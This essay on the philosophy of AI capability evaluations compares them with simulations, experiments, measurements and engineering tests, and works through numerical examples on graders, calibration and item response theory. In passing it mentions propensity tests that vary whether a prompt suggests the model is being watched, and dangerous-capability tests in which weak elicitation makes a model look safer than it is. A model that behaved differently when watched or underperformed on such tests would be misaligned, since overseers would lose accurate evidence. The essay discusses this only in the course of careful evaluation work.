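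These experiments also have a practical aim. Schiaffonati classes them as "directly action-guiding", the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's term for studies that try out a method for reaching a practical goal, which people might later use outside the experiment. One of Hansson's examples is a painkiller trial, since doctors may later prescribe the drug. An evaluator who tests an AI model for a hospital is doing something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giuseppe Primiero, another philosopher of computing, also holds that explorative work helps people to solve problems more than to explain or predict.

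Many evaluations fit this description. An evaluator who gives a new AI model a week of office work, with no firm expectation of how it will do, is exploring. So is a company that tests its own AI model to improve it. The company also breaks the traditional rule that experimenters should stand outside the system they study, a rule that Schiaffonati thinks people who build and test their own artefacts can seldom follow. It is reasonable to call such work experimental, but the term then implies less credibility than it does for a controlled experiment, where much of the credibility comes from decisions the researcher made before seeing any results.

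### Boge's compromise

The philosopher Florian Boge argues in *Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018) that simulations are "surrogate experiments", a position between Parker's and Beisbart's. In his view, a person who simulates a star carries out an experiment, but knowingly on the wrong kind of system, because that system has some connection to stars that they can exploit. Boge grants that a simulation has the logic of a valid argument, but denies that scientists use it, or gain knowledge from it, as they would with an argument.

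Beisbart proposes a similar-sounding view, that a simulation is a surrogate for an experiment. The scientist chooses starting values instead of preparing a system, and studies the output instead of observing the system's reaction. In this way the scientist models a possible experiment, but Beisbart says a modelled experiment is no more an experiment than fake snow is snow.

Boge objects that this arbitrarily separates computer simulations from other kinds of simulation. For example, an engineer can build an electric circuit to find out how a spring would vibrate, and nobody doubts that the engineer acts on the circuit and observes it. Beisbart set such cases aside because he thinks they differ significantly from computer simulations. His own arguments give him some reason to do so, since the engineer knows which circuit is on the bench and what the meter shows about it.

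Applying Boge's definition requires knowing when a system is of the wrong kind. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), which discusses physical systems that stand in for black holes, offers a test. Researchers are doing an experiment rather than a simulation if they believe that the system they are handling is of the same kind as the one they want to know about. What counts as the same kind depends partly on their purpose.

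If an evaluator tests the same AI model that the hospital will use, the model is not a surrogate. The parts of Boge's definition about surrogates and an exploitable connection to another kind of system then don't apply, and the rest describes an ordinary experiment. The model's surroundings may still include surrogates, though. If the evaluator connects the model to a mock records system full of invented patients, those patients are surrogates for real ones, and the test is an experiment on an AI model inside a simulated hospital.

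### One run, two questions

An AI model can itself be the wrong kind of system. Some social scientists now survey AI models in place of people. They describe a person in the prompt by details such as age, sex and education, and ask the model how that person would answer.

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 descriptions of voters who support a left-wing party, and 1,000 more that are identical except that the party is right-wing. The researcher asks an AI model whether each voter supports a higher fuel tax. The model answers yes for 72 per cent of the left-wing voters and 31 per cent of the right-wing ones, a gap of 41 percentage points.

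If the researcher wants to know about voters but has questioned only the AI model, the object is the model and the target is the electorate. The run is a simulation, at least in the broad sense of a computer system intended to mimic another system, a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Michael Weisberg. In Boge's terms it is a surrogate experiment, and the researcher has to show that the connection between the AI model's answers and voters' answers is good enough to use.

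A second researcher might want to know how the AI model reacts to the name of a party, and could send the same 2,000 prompts and get the same answers. In this case, the AI model is both the object and the target. The researcher has changed one detail, kept the others fixed and observed the effect in order to learn about the model. This counts as an experiment under Beisbart's three conditions and by most stricter standards too.

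The two researchers can also be wrong in different ways. Suppose a survey of real voters finds 65 per cent support on the left and 40 per cent on the right, a gap of 25 points. Anyone who concluded from the AI model that the gap among voters was 41 points would be mistaken, but it would still be true that changing the party in the prompt changed the model's answers by 41 points. The survey makes that result more interesting, because it suggests that the model exaggerates the difference between the parties.

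To tell whether a run was a simulation or an experiment, even someone with a complete record of it would need to know what the researcher was trying to find out. Beisbart is already committed to something like this, because his third condition concerns the researcher's aim. That condition is also why he could allow that a run of a simulation program may be an experiment when its purpose is to test the machine.

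### When an AI model's answers can stand in for people's

A researcher who uses an AI model to learn about voters needs a reason to think that it answers as they would. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons researchers give. A common approach is to compare the model's answers with people's in some studies, find that they match reasonably well, and then rely on the model in related studies that have no human answers.

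Some of the matches are close. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth to build a simulated version of each. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If a person repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, a simulation performing at that level would get about 68 per cent right.

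Other comparisons show that agreement with human results can be misleading. Cui and colleagues tried AI models on 156 randomly selected studies. The AI models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects reported in the original studies. But depending on the AI model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. An AI model that finds effects nearly everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones, so its agreement with them is little evidence that it will be right in a new case.

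Jessica Hullman and colleagues accept that a rough match between an AI model's answers and people's may be enough for exploratory work, such as spotting a confusing question before a survey goes out. They reject it for confirmatory research, which is supposed to test a hypothesis and come with statistical guarantees. Their paper *Validating language models as study participants* gives two conditions for directly replacing people's answers with the model's, unless the researcher can make strong assumptions about how they sampled their questions. The study's questions must not overlap with the model's training data, and the statistical conditions that allow the researcher to estimate the human quantity must still hold when the model's answers replace human ones.

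An AI model can violate the statistical conditions even if it is right on average. Suppose it overstates support for the fuel tax by 5 points among city voters and understates it by 5 points among rural voters. If the two groups are the same size, the national figure is correct. But the estimated difference between city and rural voters is wrong by 10 points, and that difference may be the subject of the study.

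The alternative that Hullman and colleagues favour is statistical calibration, in which the researcher also questions some people and uses their answers to correct the AI model's. In a simple version, the researcher asks 500 real voters about the fuel tax and has the AI model answer for descriptions of the same 500. Suppose 52 per cent of the voters say yes, while the AI model says yes for 58 per cent of them. The AI model then answers for 20,000 further descriptions and says yes for 60 per cent. The corrected estimate is:

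60 + (52 − 58) = 54 per cent

The 500 voters alone would have given 52 per cent. The larger set suggests that this sample happened to contain slightly too few supporters, and the correction offsets the AI model's tendency to answer yes too often. As long as the 500 are a fair sample of the population that the 20,000 descriptions represent, the AI model's errors do not bias the estimate, though large errors make it less precise.

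The gains so far are small. According to Hullman, in the few existing demonstrations with human subjects, calibration improved precision by at most as much as recruiting about 15 per cent more participants would have, even when the simulated sample was much larger than the human one. At that rate, 500 voters and 20,000 simulated ones would give about the same precision as 575 voters. Hullman attributes the small gains partly to how noisy human behaviour is in such studies, which limits how well any AI model could predict it.

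## The view that simulation is a third way of doing science

Many people who run simulations reject the idea that simulation must be either calculation or experiment. In a 1987 essay that Winsberg quotes, Norman Zabusky wrote that supercomputers offered a way of working "coequal with laboratory experiments and observations, and with theory and analysis". Philosophers have since made at least three different claims of this kind. Some place simulation between theory and experiment. Others regard it as a distinct method that needs its own account of when to believe a result. Ramón Alvarado argues that a simulation is an instrument, like a telescope, and therefore neither a theory nor an experiment.

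### Between theory and experiment

In 1990 the physicist and philosopher Fritz Rohrlich described simulation as a new methodology "somewhere intermediate" between theoretical physics and the methods of experiment and observation. Paul Humphreys, who also gave an early argument for the identity thesis, described "numerical experimentation" similarly. The sociologist Deb Dowling explained that the idea is attractive because people who simulate manipulate equations, as theorists do, but also fiddle with machines and watch what happens.

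The historian Peter Galison reached a similar view by studying the random-number simulations physicists used to design the first hydrogen bomb. These borrowed from both theory and experiment, and Galison wrote that they put physics in a place "at once nowhere and everywhere" on the usual map of methods. According to Winsberg, this view helped Galison explain how theorists, experimenters and people from different disciplines could work together.

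Frigg and Reiss argued that if simulation literally lies between theory and experiment, it must do so on some scale, as gold lies between silver and platinum in density. They considered reliability and found that simulation doesn't always rank between the other two. The walls of a wind tunnel disturb the airflow, so a simulation adjusted to fit outdoor measurements may be a better guide to the atmosphere than the tunnel is. And a simple theoretical model of the human ankle's mechanics, which includes little more than the joint's geometry, has made predictions about its stability that agree well with clinical data.

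"Between" could also mean that simulation is a mixture of theory and experiment, or that it mediates between them. Frigg and Reiss accept both descriptions, but they point out that thought experiments are mixtures in the same sense and that ordinary scientific models also mediate between theories and data. Winsberg thinks that placing simulation between theory and experiment is "at best, a good place to start", because it doesn't explain how a simulation produces knowledge.

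The description fits capability evaluations even less well. The evaluator with the 200 science questions has no theory of how the AI model will answer them, so the evaluation does not combine theory with experiment. The AI model's arithmetic cannot serve as the theory, because it is part of what the evaluator is studying.

### Three features of simulation

Winsberg himself thinks of simulation as a kind of theorising, in which scientists start from general principles and build a model of a particular system. But he thinks deciding which results to believe is much more like laboratory work, and that philosophers had no good account of it. He called this reasoning downward, motley and autonomous, as it is in climate simulations, and argued that any good account must explain all three features.

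The reasoning is downward because it goes from an accepted theory to a particular case. A climate program, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses established physics to calculate how air flows between them, and scientists don't run it to test that physics. Philosophers of science had mostly studied reasoning in the other direction, from observations up to theories.

It is motley because theory is only one of many ingredients. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of clouds, which form on too small a scale for the program to calculate directly. The program needs a rule for estimating how much of a box is cloudy from its average humidity, and no such rule can be exact. Suppose cloud forms only where the humidity reaches 100 per cent. A box with 80 per cent humidity throughout has no cloud, but a box with 100 per cent in one half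 and 60 per cent in the other has the same average and is half cloudy. The modellers have to find a rule that works well enough overall, and much of this work is trial and error.

Reasoning from simulations is autonomous because scientists cannot justify the results just by comparing them with observations. They mostly use simulations where observations are scarce or, as with the climate of 2100, not yet possible.

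Researchers can compare one simulation with another. Durán (2023), in *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations and Their Role as Exploratory Strategies*, describes two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people with their households and schools, while the other represented populations and the travel between them. When each infected person initially passed the disease to an average of 1.5 others, the first simulation predicted that 26 per cent of people would catch it and the second predicted 36 per cent. When the average was 2.3, the predictions were 49 and 56 per cent. The simulations agreed more closely about the more infectious disease, but even perfect agreement would not have ruled out a shared mistake.

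To explain why scientists trust such results, Winsberg draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that experiments "have a life of their own". Laboratory techniques gain credibility over years of use and can keep it even when theories change. Winsberg thinks simulation techniques, such as ways of dividing up a fluid or handling a shock wave, gain credibility in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this to mean that running a technique is enough to justify it.

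### Whether the combination is new

Frigg and Reiss object that scientists who work with pencil and paper do all of this too. For example, physicists can model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid without a computer, and this model also relies on fudge factors. Frigg and Reiss add that reaching a result in a downward, motley and autonomous way does not by itself make it credible. Real-business-cycle models, which economists use to study booms and recessions, have all three features but are not known for reliable results. Winsberg replied that he meant the features as facts that an account of simulation has to explain, not as reasons to believe a result.

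He also replied that simulation is new in having all three features at once. This is hard to accept if it means that no earlier work combined them. Long before electronic computers, astronomers calculated by hand how hot the inside of the sun must be. They started from the theory of gases and gravity, made drastic simplifications and had no way of observing the interior.

But Frigg and Reiss accept that simulation raises a new problem, because it is difficult to test a simulation's assumptions separately from its calculation. Scientists who solve a model exactly by hand do not have this problem. If the model disagrees with the data, they know that something is wrong with its assumptions, unless they made a mistake in solving it.

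Humphreys (2008) replied to an early version of Frigg and Reiss's paper in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He argued that the real novelty of these methods is that they "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know everything about it that matters to whether its results are justified. The process is essentially opaque to human beings if, given their abilities, they could never know all of this. Until the 1940s, people could follow every step from a theory to its application, at least by sharing the work. Most simulations have too many steps, carried out too fast, for any group of people to check.

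### The three features in capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, the evaluator reasons upwards, from 200 observed answers to a general claim about the AI model, so the evaluation is not downward in Winsberg's sense. The answer key depends on accepted science, such as the fact that sound travels faster in water than in air, but that science implies nothing about how an AI model will answer. The evaluator can use statistical theory to estimate how much the 70 per cent might have varied with a different sample of questions, but could not have used it to predict the 70 per cent.

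This separates evaluations from climate simulations, but not from every simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Parker objected that Winsberg's features fit the physical sciences best. Schelling did not derive his chessboard of neighbours from any established theory of cities. Durán describes a simulation of an airborne anthrax outbreak in which each simulated person is either uninfected or has been infected for 24, 48 or 72 hours. The programmers wrote the branching paths of the infection directly into the code instead of deriving them from equations.

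Evaluations are certainly motley. Suppose the evaluator's scoring program accepts only a single letter, and the AI model wrote a whole sentence, such as "The answer is B", in 12 of its 140 correct replies. The strict program gives a score of 64 per cent (128 out of 200), while one that can read sentences gives 70 per cent. No theory determines which program to use. The strict program is wrong to reject the sentences if the purpose is to measure knowledge of science, but right if the replies have to go into another program that can read only single letters.

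Not all of the evaluator's practical choices are like this. Changing the scoring program doesn't affect the AI model's replies, but changing the prompt can, in which case the evaluator is observing a slightly different object. A bad rule for clouds can make a simulation's result false, but an unusual prompt doesn't make an evaluation's result false. The evaluator is wrong only if they assume the result also holds for ordinary prompts.

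As with simulations, it can be hard to tell where a fault lies. If an AI model fails a programming task, it may be unable to write the program, the scaffold may have cut off its work, or the grader may have rejected a correct solution. An evaluator can often find out which by reading the record of the attempt and running the task again with one thing changed. Climate modellers can also rerun their program, but they can't yet compare its projections with the future climate.

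Whether an evaluation is autonomous depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Anyone with access to the same AI model can check the 70 per cent by asking the questions again, and can check a claim about similar questions by writing more of them. But if the evaluator wants to know whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon, experts can only judge the model's instructions, because nobody can ethically follow them to see whether they work. The evaluation then takes the place of an observation that nobody will make, as simulations often do.

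Evaluations are therefore always motley, sometimes autonomous and hardly ever downward. Winsberg replied that simulation is special because it combines all three. If he is right, evaluations are not special in the same way.

Simulations and AI capability evaluations also differ in how their methods gain credibility. A technique for simulating shock waves becomes more trustworthy as people use it successfully, because using it doesn't change how shock waves behave. A published benchmark may become less trustworthy with use, because its questions can end up in the training text of later AI models. Evaluators' general skills, such as knowing how to write new questions and which mistakes graders tend to make, can still gain credibility over time.

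Humphreys's point about opacity also applies differently to evaluations. Nobody can follow all the arithmetic that produces an AI model's reply, but in an evaluation this arithmetic is part of what is being studied. Scientists have always studied things they do not fully understand, and Lenski could measure the size of his bacteria without knowing every chemical reaction in them. Opacity is a new kind of problem when it affects the tools used to investigate, as it does for a scientist who relies on a simulation to learn about a star. An evaluator's tools may be just a list of questions and a short scoring program, both of which a person can read.

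### Simulations as instruments

In his doctoral dissertation, *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2020) argues that both sides of the older debate confused simulations with what scientists use them for. He distinguishes a simulation from a model because a simulation has to run, while a model can exist on paper. He also thinks a simulation must differ from an experiment, since it can imitate a whole experiment, including the set-up. In his view, a simulation is a technical artefact, a device designed and built for a purpose, which scientists can use for both calculation and experiments.

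The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Alvarado, a simulation has a role like that of a microscope or telescope but works more like a thermometer, because it has to do something in order to represent anything. On this view, a bad simulation is still a simulation, just as a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. Humphreys, by contrast, once defined a simulation as something that correctly represents its target, which implies that a program that gets a storm wrong has not simulated it.

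Alvarado discusses the objection that simulation is too varied to be an instrument. A simulation study needs mathematicians, programmers and specialists in the subject, and it can change how a whole science works, so it may seem more like a profession such as medicine. He replies that the telescope also brought together several crafts and transformed a science, yet everyone calls it an instrument.

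This is a convincing account of what a simulation is, but it does not settle what a scientist is doing with one. A person can use a telescope to observe a planet or to test a new lens. Alvarado's view is close to this, since he calls simulation a special kind of instrument and denies that it is a separate way of doing science. Someone could agree with him and still ask whether a particular use of the instrument is a calculation or an experiment.

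In a capability evaluation, the AI model is usually the object of study rather than the instrument, even though it is also a program running on a computer. The instrument is the evaluator's equipment, which includes the questions, the answer key and the grader.

A scaffold can be part of the testing equipment or part of what is being tested. When a doctor tests a patient's heart on a treadmill, the treadmill is equipment because it is there only for the test. A scaffold is also equipment if an evaluator builds it only to find out what an AI model can do with good tools. But if a hospital is going to use the model with that same scaffold, the scaffold is part of what the evaluator is testing.

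### When one AI model marks another

Many evaluators use an AI model to mark open-ended answers, so that one AI model is part of the instrument and another is the object. Suppose that an AI grader accepts 90 per cent of the answers that human experts consider right, but also 20 per cent of those they consider wrong. An older AI model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, and a newer one answers 160 correctly:

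| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score from grader | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 108 of 120 | 16 of 80 | 62% | 60% |
| Newer AI model | 144 of 160 | 8 of 40 | 76% | 80% |

Both scores look roughly right, but the grader has reduced a 20-point improvement to 14 points. An evaluator who knows the grader's two error rates can easily correct this. The grader's score is 20 per cent plus 0.7 times the true score, so subtracting 20 and dividing by 0.7 gives the true scores of 60 and 80 per cent.

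The correction works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with both AI models. Suppose the newer model writes more persuasively, so the grader accepts half of its 40 wrong answers. The grader then passes 164 answers, a score of 82 per cent, and the correction raises this to 89 per cent, although the true figure is 80.

To find out whether this is happening, the evaluator can have experts mark some answers from each AI model and see how often the grader agrees with them. During this check, the grader is the object of study, and the experts' marks are part of the instrument. So the same AI model can be an object of study or part of an instrument, depending on how someone is using it, and nobody could tell which by inspecting its weights.

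AI graders also raise the problem that Humphreys described. When a short scoring program marks an answer wrong, the evaluator can find the line of code responsible. An AI grader may give a reason for its mark, but the evaluator cannot follow the calculation that produced either the mark or the reason. The opaque process is part of the investigation's method, as it is in a simulation. Alvarado insists that people should trust an instrument because of evidence about that instrument, not simply because experts built it or its mathematics is sound. An AI grader that does well on general benchmarks may still be poor at marking chemistry answers.

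### Evaluations as engineering tests

Evaluations also resemble the tests that engineers run on their products. Suppose that a ladder must hold 150 kilograms for one minute. An engineer loads it, waits and records whether it holds. The engineer is testing the ladder rather than a theory, so if it breaks, something is wrong with the ladder. When a scientist's prediction fails in an experiment, the failure usually counts against the theory behind the prediction rather than the object being studied.

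This difference arises because artefacts have purposes. Giuseppe Primiero has made a related point about simulations of artificial societies. He thinks that when there is no existing system to compare a simulation with, researchers have to check it against the system they intended. Similarly, a hospital can decide what it needs from an AI model and then test for it. It might require that at least 98 per cent of the model's patient summaries list every medicine correctly.

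But a test can also be an experiment. The engineer acts on the ladder, observes it and wants to know how it reacts, which is all that Beisbart's three conditions require. It is a test because somebody has also set a requirement, and an experiment can include a requirement too. So the comparison with engineering does not show that evaluations are a third category, separate from calculations and experiments.

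Some AI evaluations have no requirement to test against. Nobody has written down everything that a general-purpose AI model is supposed to do, so a score of 70 per cent on science questions is neither a pass nor a fail until someone says what the model is for. An evaluator who sets harder and harder tasks until the model fails is like an engineer who loads a new material until it breaks, to find out what people could build with it.

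Tests for dangerous capabilities do have a requirement, but an AI model meets it by failing the tasks, whereas the ladder meets its requirement by holding the weight. An evaluator who uses a poor prompt or a clumsy scaffold therefore makes the AI model look safer than it is. This is like certifying the ladder for 150 kilograms after loading it with 50, except that anyone can read the weight on the ladder, and there is no agreed scale for how hard an evaluator has tried.

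### Experiments in which control comes later

Many evaluations are exploratory, like the robot trials that Schiaffonati describes. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle, on whose work Durán draws, described similar experiments from periods when scientists had no reliable theory, and sometimes not even suitable concepts. Charles Dufay, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday worked this way in the early study of electricity. Exploratory experimenters vary many conditions to find out which ones matter, and look for regularities they can state in general terms.

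Durán argues that simulations can explore in the same way. The philosopher Axel Gelfert is less impressed by varying the numbers in a model, because he thinks this "may come too cheaply" and that fitting a curve is not like interfering with nature. Durán replies that simulations let scientists try far more conditions, over wider ranges, than they otherwise could. Trying new conditions is also easy in an evaluation, but Gelfert's contrast with nature is weaker there because the evaluator puts each new question to the system they want to understand.

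Evaluators may also lack suitable concepts, since they may not know whether "reasoning" is one ability or several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Primiero as saying that in exploratory work with computers "control is a posteriori", meaning that researchers add controls late, often when people are already using the artefact.

For example, an evaluator might try 20 changes to the wording of some arithmetic questions and notice that the AI model does worse when a question includes an irrelevant number. The drop could easily be due to chance. If each change had a 5 per cent probability of appearing to matter when it did not, and the 20 results were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. So the evaluator writes 100 new questions and asks each with and without an irrelevant number. Suppose the model gets 80 right without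 the number and 62 with it. The evaluator could not have designed this controlled comparison before exploring.

The first stage gave the evaluator a hypothesis, and the second gave good evidence for it. The evidence would have been much weaker if the evaluator had reported only the first stage or reused the original questions for the comparison. A hospital that already uses an AI model could do the same by collecting the answers that doctors correct and building controlled tests around them. But some of the mistakes they correct may already have harmed patients.

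## The view that evaluations are measurements

Many evaluators see their work as measurement, much like a nurse taking a patient's temperature. The nurse wants the value of one property and uses an instrument that responds to it, and few people would call this an experiment. NIST calls automated benchmarks a measurement instrument, and a company that reports a score of 70 per cent on science questions usually presents it as a measure of how good its AI model is at science. On this view, "experiment" is the wrong word for an evaluation, or at least leaves out its main purpose.

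### Whether a simulation can measure anything

Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some simulations have the same standing as experimental measurements, because measuring already depends on models. One of Morrison's examples is the use of a pendulum to measure g, the acceleration due to gravity. For narrow swings, physics gives:

g = 4π² × L / T²

Here L is the pendulum's length and T is the time it takes to swing out and back. The one-metre pendulum released from 60 degrees takes about 2.15 seconds, so the formula gives 39.5 / 4.62, or about 8.5 metres per second squared. The true value is about 9.8. The formula is inaccurate for a swing as wide as 60 degrees, and the scientist needs a more detailed model of the pendulum to correct the result. Since nobody can get a realistic value of g without such corrections, Morrison concluded that models, including those run as computer simulations,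 can function as measuring instruments.

Boge, in *Models*, replies that something can be necessary for a measurement without being a measuring instrument. A measurement has a physical part, in which an instrument responds to the thing being measured, and an inferential part, in which the scientist works out a result from the readings. The model of the pendulum belongs to the inferential part.

Simulating a star involves no physical interaction with the star. The philosopher Ronald Giere had already made this objection to Morrison, and Boge supports it with a thought experiment. A clairvoyant physicist knows in advance what state a system will be in and keeps adjusting a dial to match. The dial is always right but measures nothing, because the system doesn't move it. Boge adds that when a simulation gives a surprising result, the cause must be the simulation model or the computer, not the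 star. Massimi and Bhimji, who defend a view like Morrison's, answered that a simulation can have less direct contact with its target, for example through the data scientists use to calibrate it. Boge considers this contact too remote.

The metrologists Giordani and Mari (2026) write in *Measurement and simulation* that a simulation can do some of the calculating in a measurement but is not a kind of measurement. Wendy Parker discusses a case in which a thermometer slightly changes the temperature of a very small cup of tea, and a scientist uses a simulation to work out how hot the tea was beforehand. Parker was willing to call the simulation's output a measurement outcome, but the simulation still depended on a reading from a thermometer in the tea.

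An evaluator interacts directly with the AI model, as someone does with tea when they put a thermometer in it. The AI model's replies to the questions determine what the evaluator records. If the company retrains the AI model, the score may change even though the evaluator has changed nothing. A surprising score may come from an error in the answer key, but it may also come from the AI model, whereas a surprising result in a simulation of a star cannot come from the star. So the objection to Morrison does not apply to an evaluator who wants to know about the AI model they ran.

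It is still unclear which property the evaluator has measured. Giordani and Mari distinguish the property that someone intends to measure from the one that affects the instrument. A thermometer hung in direct sunlight to measure the air temperature will read too high, even though it is working perfectly. In an evaluation, the score depends on how the AI model answers 200 particular questions in a particular wording. The evaluator usually intends to measure something broader, such as an ability to reason about science, and nobody can check whether the score reflects that ability without saying what the ability is.

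### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that a capability is a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one has to find out how the chance of breaking depends on the force. An AI model's capability at arithmetic is similarly a relationship between the features of a problem and the chance of a correct answer. Voudouris and colleagues write this as:

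p(v | π, θ)

On this view, a disposition is the probability that a system with internal properties θ shows a behaviour v, such as giving the right answer, under conditions π. The evaluator keeps the system the same, varies the conditions and records how the probability changes. If the conditions concern difficulty, the disposition is a capability. If they concern incentives, such as whether the prompt suggests that someone is watching, Voudouris and colleagues call it a propensity.

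As with scaffolds, the evaluator first has to say which system the result will describe, because an AI model may be able to write harmful instructions even if the product built around it filters them out. The evaluator then needs a hypothesis about which conditions matter and a way of measuring them that doesn't depend on how the AI model performs. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because a problem counts as hard just because the AI model failed it. For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. They give no results, but it is easy to see what some might look like. Suppose an evaluator gives two AI models 200 additions each, with 40 at each of five lengths:

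| Digits in each number | Correct answers from AI model A | Correct answers from AI model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| 4 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 6 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| 8 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 10 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All lengths | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Both AI models score 70 per cent overall, as did the model given the science questions. But A's success rate stays high up to six digits and then drops steeply, while B's falls gradually as the numbers get longer. A shop that adds up short prices should choose A, and someone who has to add ten-digit numbers would do better with B, though neither is reliable enough to use unchecked.

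The overall score also depends on which lengths the evaluator included. With only two, four and six digits, A would have scored 97 per cent and B 75 per cent. With only six, eight and ten digits, A would have scored 50 per cent and B 65 per cent. Neither's success rate at any given length would have changed.

Voudouris and colleagues compare an ordinary benchmark score to trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight things into the tea, including glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and records whether the liquids pass a mark, the chocolate melts and the people flinch. Five of the eight react, so the tea scores 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of objects could also change the score. The 70 per cent on the science questions has the same weakness, because the questions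 differ in difficulty and nobody has measured by how much.

Even the table does not show why A fails. Long additions usually involve more carrying than short ones, so either length or carrying could be the cause. The evaluator can separate the two by comparing sums of equal length, such as 1,234 + 4,321, which needs no carrying, and 6,789 + 4,321, which needs it in every column. Suppose A gets 36 of 40 eight-digit additions right when no column carries, and 4 of 40 when every column does. Then carrying causes most of the failures, and the evaluator has learned this without looking at A's weights.

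Voudouris and colleagues also hope that such measurements will let evaluators predict what AI models would do in tests that are too dangerous to run, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This is risky because performance can change suddenly. An evaluator who had tested A only as far as six digits would have seen success rates of 100, 100 and 90 per cent, and could easily have predicted about 80 per cent at eight digits, when the actual rate was 45. A dangerous capability could rise just as suddenly. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is to find conditions that safe and dangerous tasks share, and that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes most tasks hard for AI models. It is much less obvious what to count in a chemistry question than in a task whose difficulty depends on the number of digits.

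### Why a score needs a theory

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability is already assuming some theory of what it is to be capable. Most evaluators just report the average. This amounts to classical test theory, an approach from the testing of people, in which a score is a true value plus random error. A common alternative, item response theory, takes the difficulty of each question into account. In its simplest form:

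probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An AI model that correctly answers 70 per cent of questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 0.85. If it correctly answers 70 per cent of questions of difficulty 1, its ability is about 1.85. The average score is the same in both cases, but the ability is higher in the second because the theory accounts for the difficulty of the questions.

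Jo and Wilson tried four theories on eight simple tasks and seven small, open AI models with 1 to 7 billion weights. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at judging whether any of five words belonged to a given category. But its ability, as estimated with item response theory, was higher on the category task, where the questions were harder.

The other two theories estimate separate skills. Applied to the same answers, they led to different explanations of why the AI models did badly at recommending films. One theory explained the failures by weak social reasoning. The other also included a lack of general knowledge as a possible cause, so its estimates of the same models' social reasoning were markedly higher.

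Jo and Wilson also tested how much wording matters by putting each question to the AI models in 20 different forms and comparing the average result with the result for the benchmark's original wording. The original wording gave accuracies up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. On a task about judging causes, a 3-billion-weight model scored higher than a 7-billion-weight model from the same family with the original wording, but lower when the scores were averaged over the new wordings. For single questions, the result on one wording typically differed from that question's average by 10 to 50 points.

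Some of that last figure is probably due to chance. The AI models' outputs were partly random, and the models seem to have answered each new wording only once. A model that guessed at a yes-or-no question would be right half the time on average, so each answer would be 50 points away from the average even if the wording made no difference. The 15-point gaps are better evidence because they average over many questions. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are more capable but now dated OpenAI models, the gaps on the film task were at most about 8 points.

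Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is correct, and ask evaluators to state which they have assumed and why. Voudouris and colleagues object that item response theory, as most AI researchers use it, works out a question's difficulty from how many AI models get it wrong, and so never identifies what makes the question hard. The ability it assigns each model also depends, they say, on which others the researchers tested. Jo and Wilson, for example, fix their scale by assuming that abilities average zero. If they added several stronger models, an unchanged model would get a lower number although its ability was the same, just as a wine glass does not become less fragile when someone tests a more fragile one beside it.

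Evaluators can sometimes test one theory against another instead of choosing by preference. If an AI model recommends films badly because it has too little information about them, its recommendations should improve when the prompt includes a short description of each film. If they don't improve, lack of information is a poor explanation.

### What it is to have a capability

AI models can also get answers right for the wrong reason. If someone tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct, but it won't be evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* proposes an account that excludes such cases. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

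They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that AI models have intentions. They mean that adding is the best explanation of the output, and they suggest a test for this. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, because it changes the sum, but replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The AI model that replies "57" to everything fails the first half of the test. An AI model that passes both halves can still give wrong answers, in which case it has tried to add and failed.

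Harding and Sharadin would have the evaluator discard the replies that fail and see how reliably the AI model succeeds on the rest. Suppose that 20 of the 60 wrong answers to the science questions were refusals, and that for 30 of the 140 right answers, the AI model picks the same letter even after the evaluator rearranges the options so that another letter is correct. It had probably memorised those letters. If all the other replies pass, 150 remain, of which 110 are right, or 73 per cent. This is close to the original 70 per cent only because the refusals had lowered the score and the memorised letters had raised it.

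Because having a capability only requires success under "some conditions", an evaluator can show that an AI model has one by finding a single prompt with which it reliably succeeds. Showing that the model lacks the capability would require ruling out every prompt, which nobody can do. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that an AI model is not dangerous.

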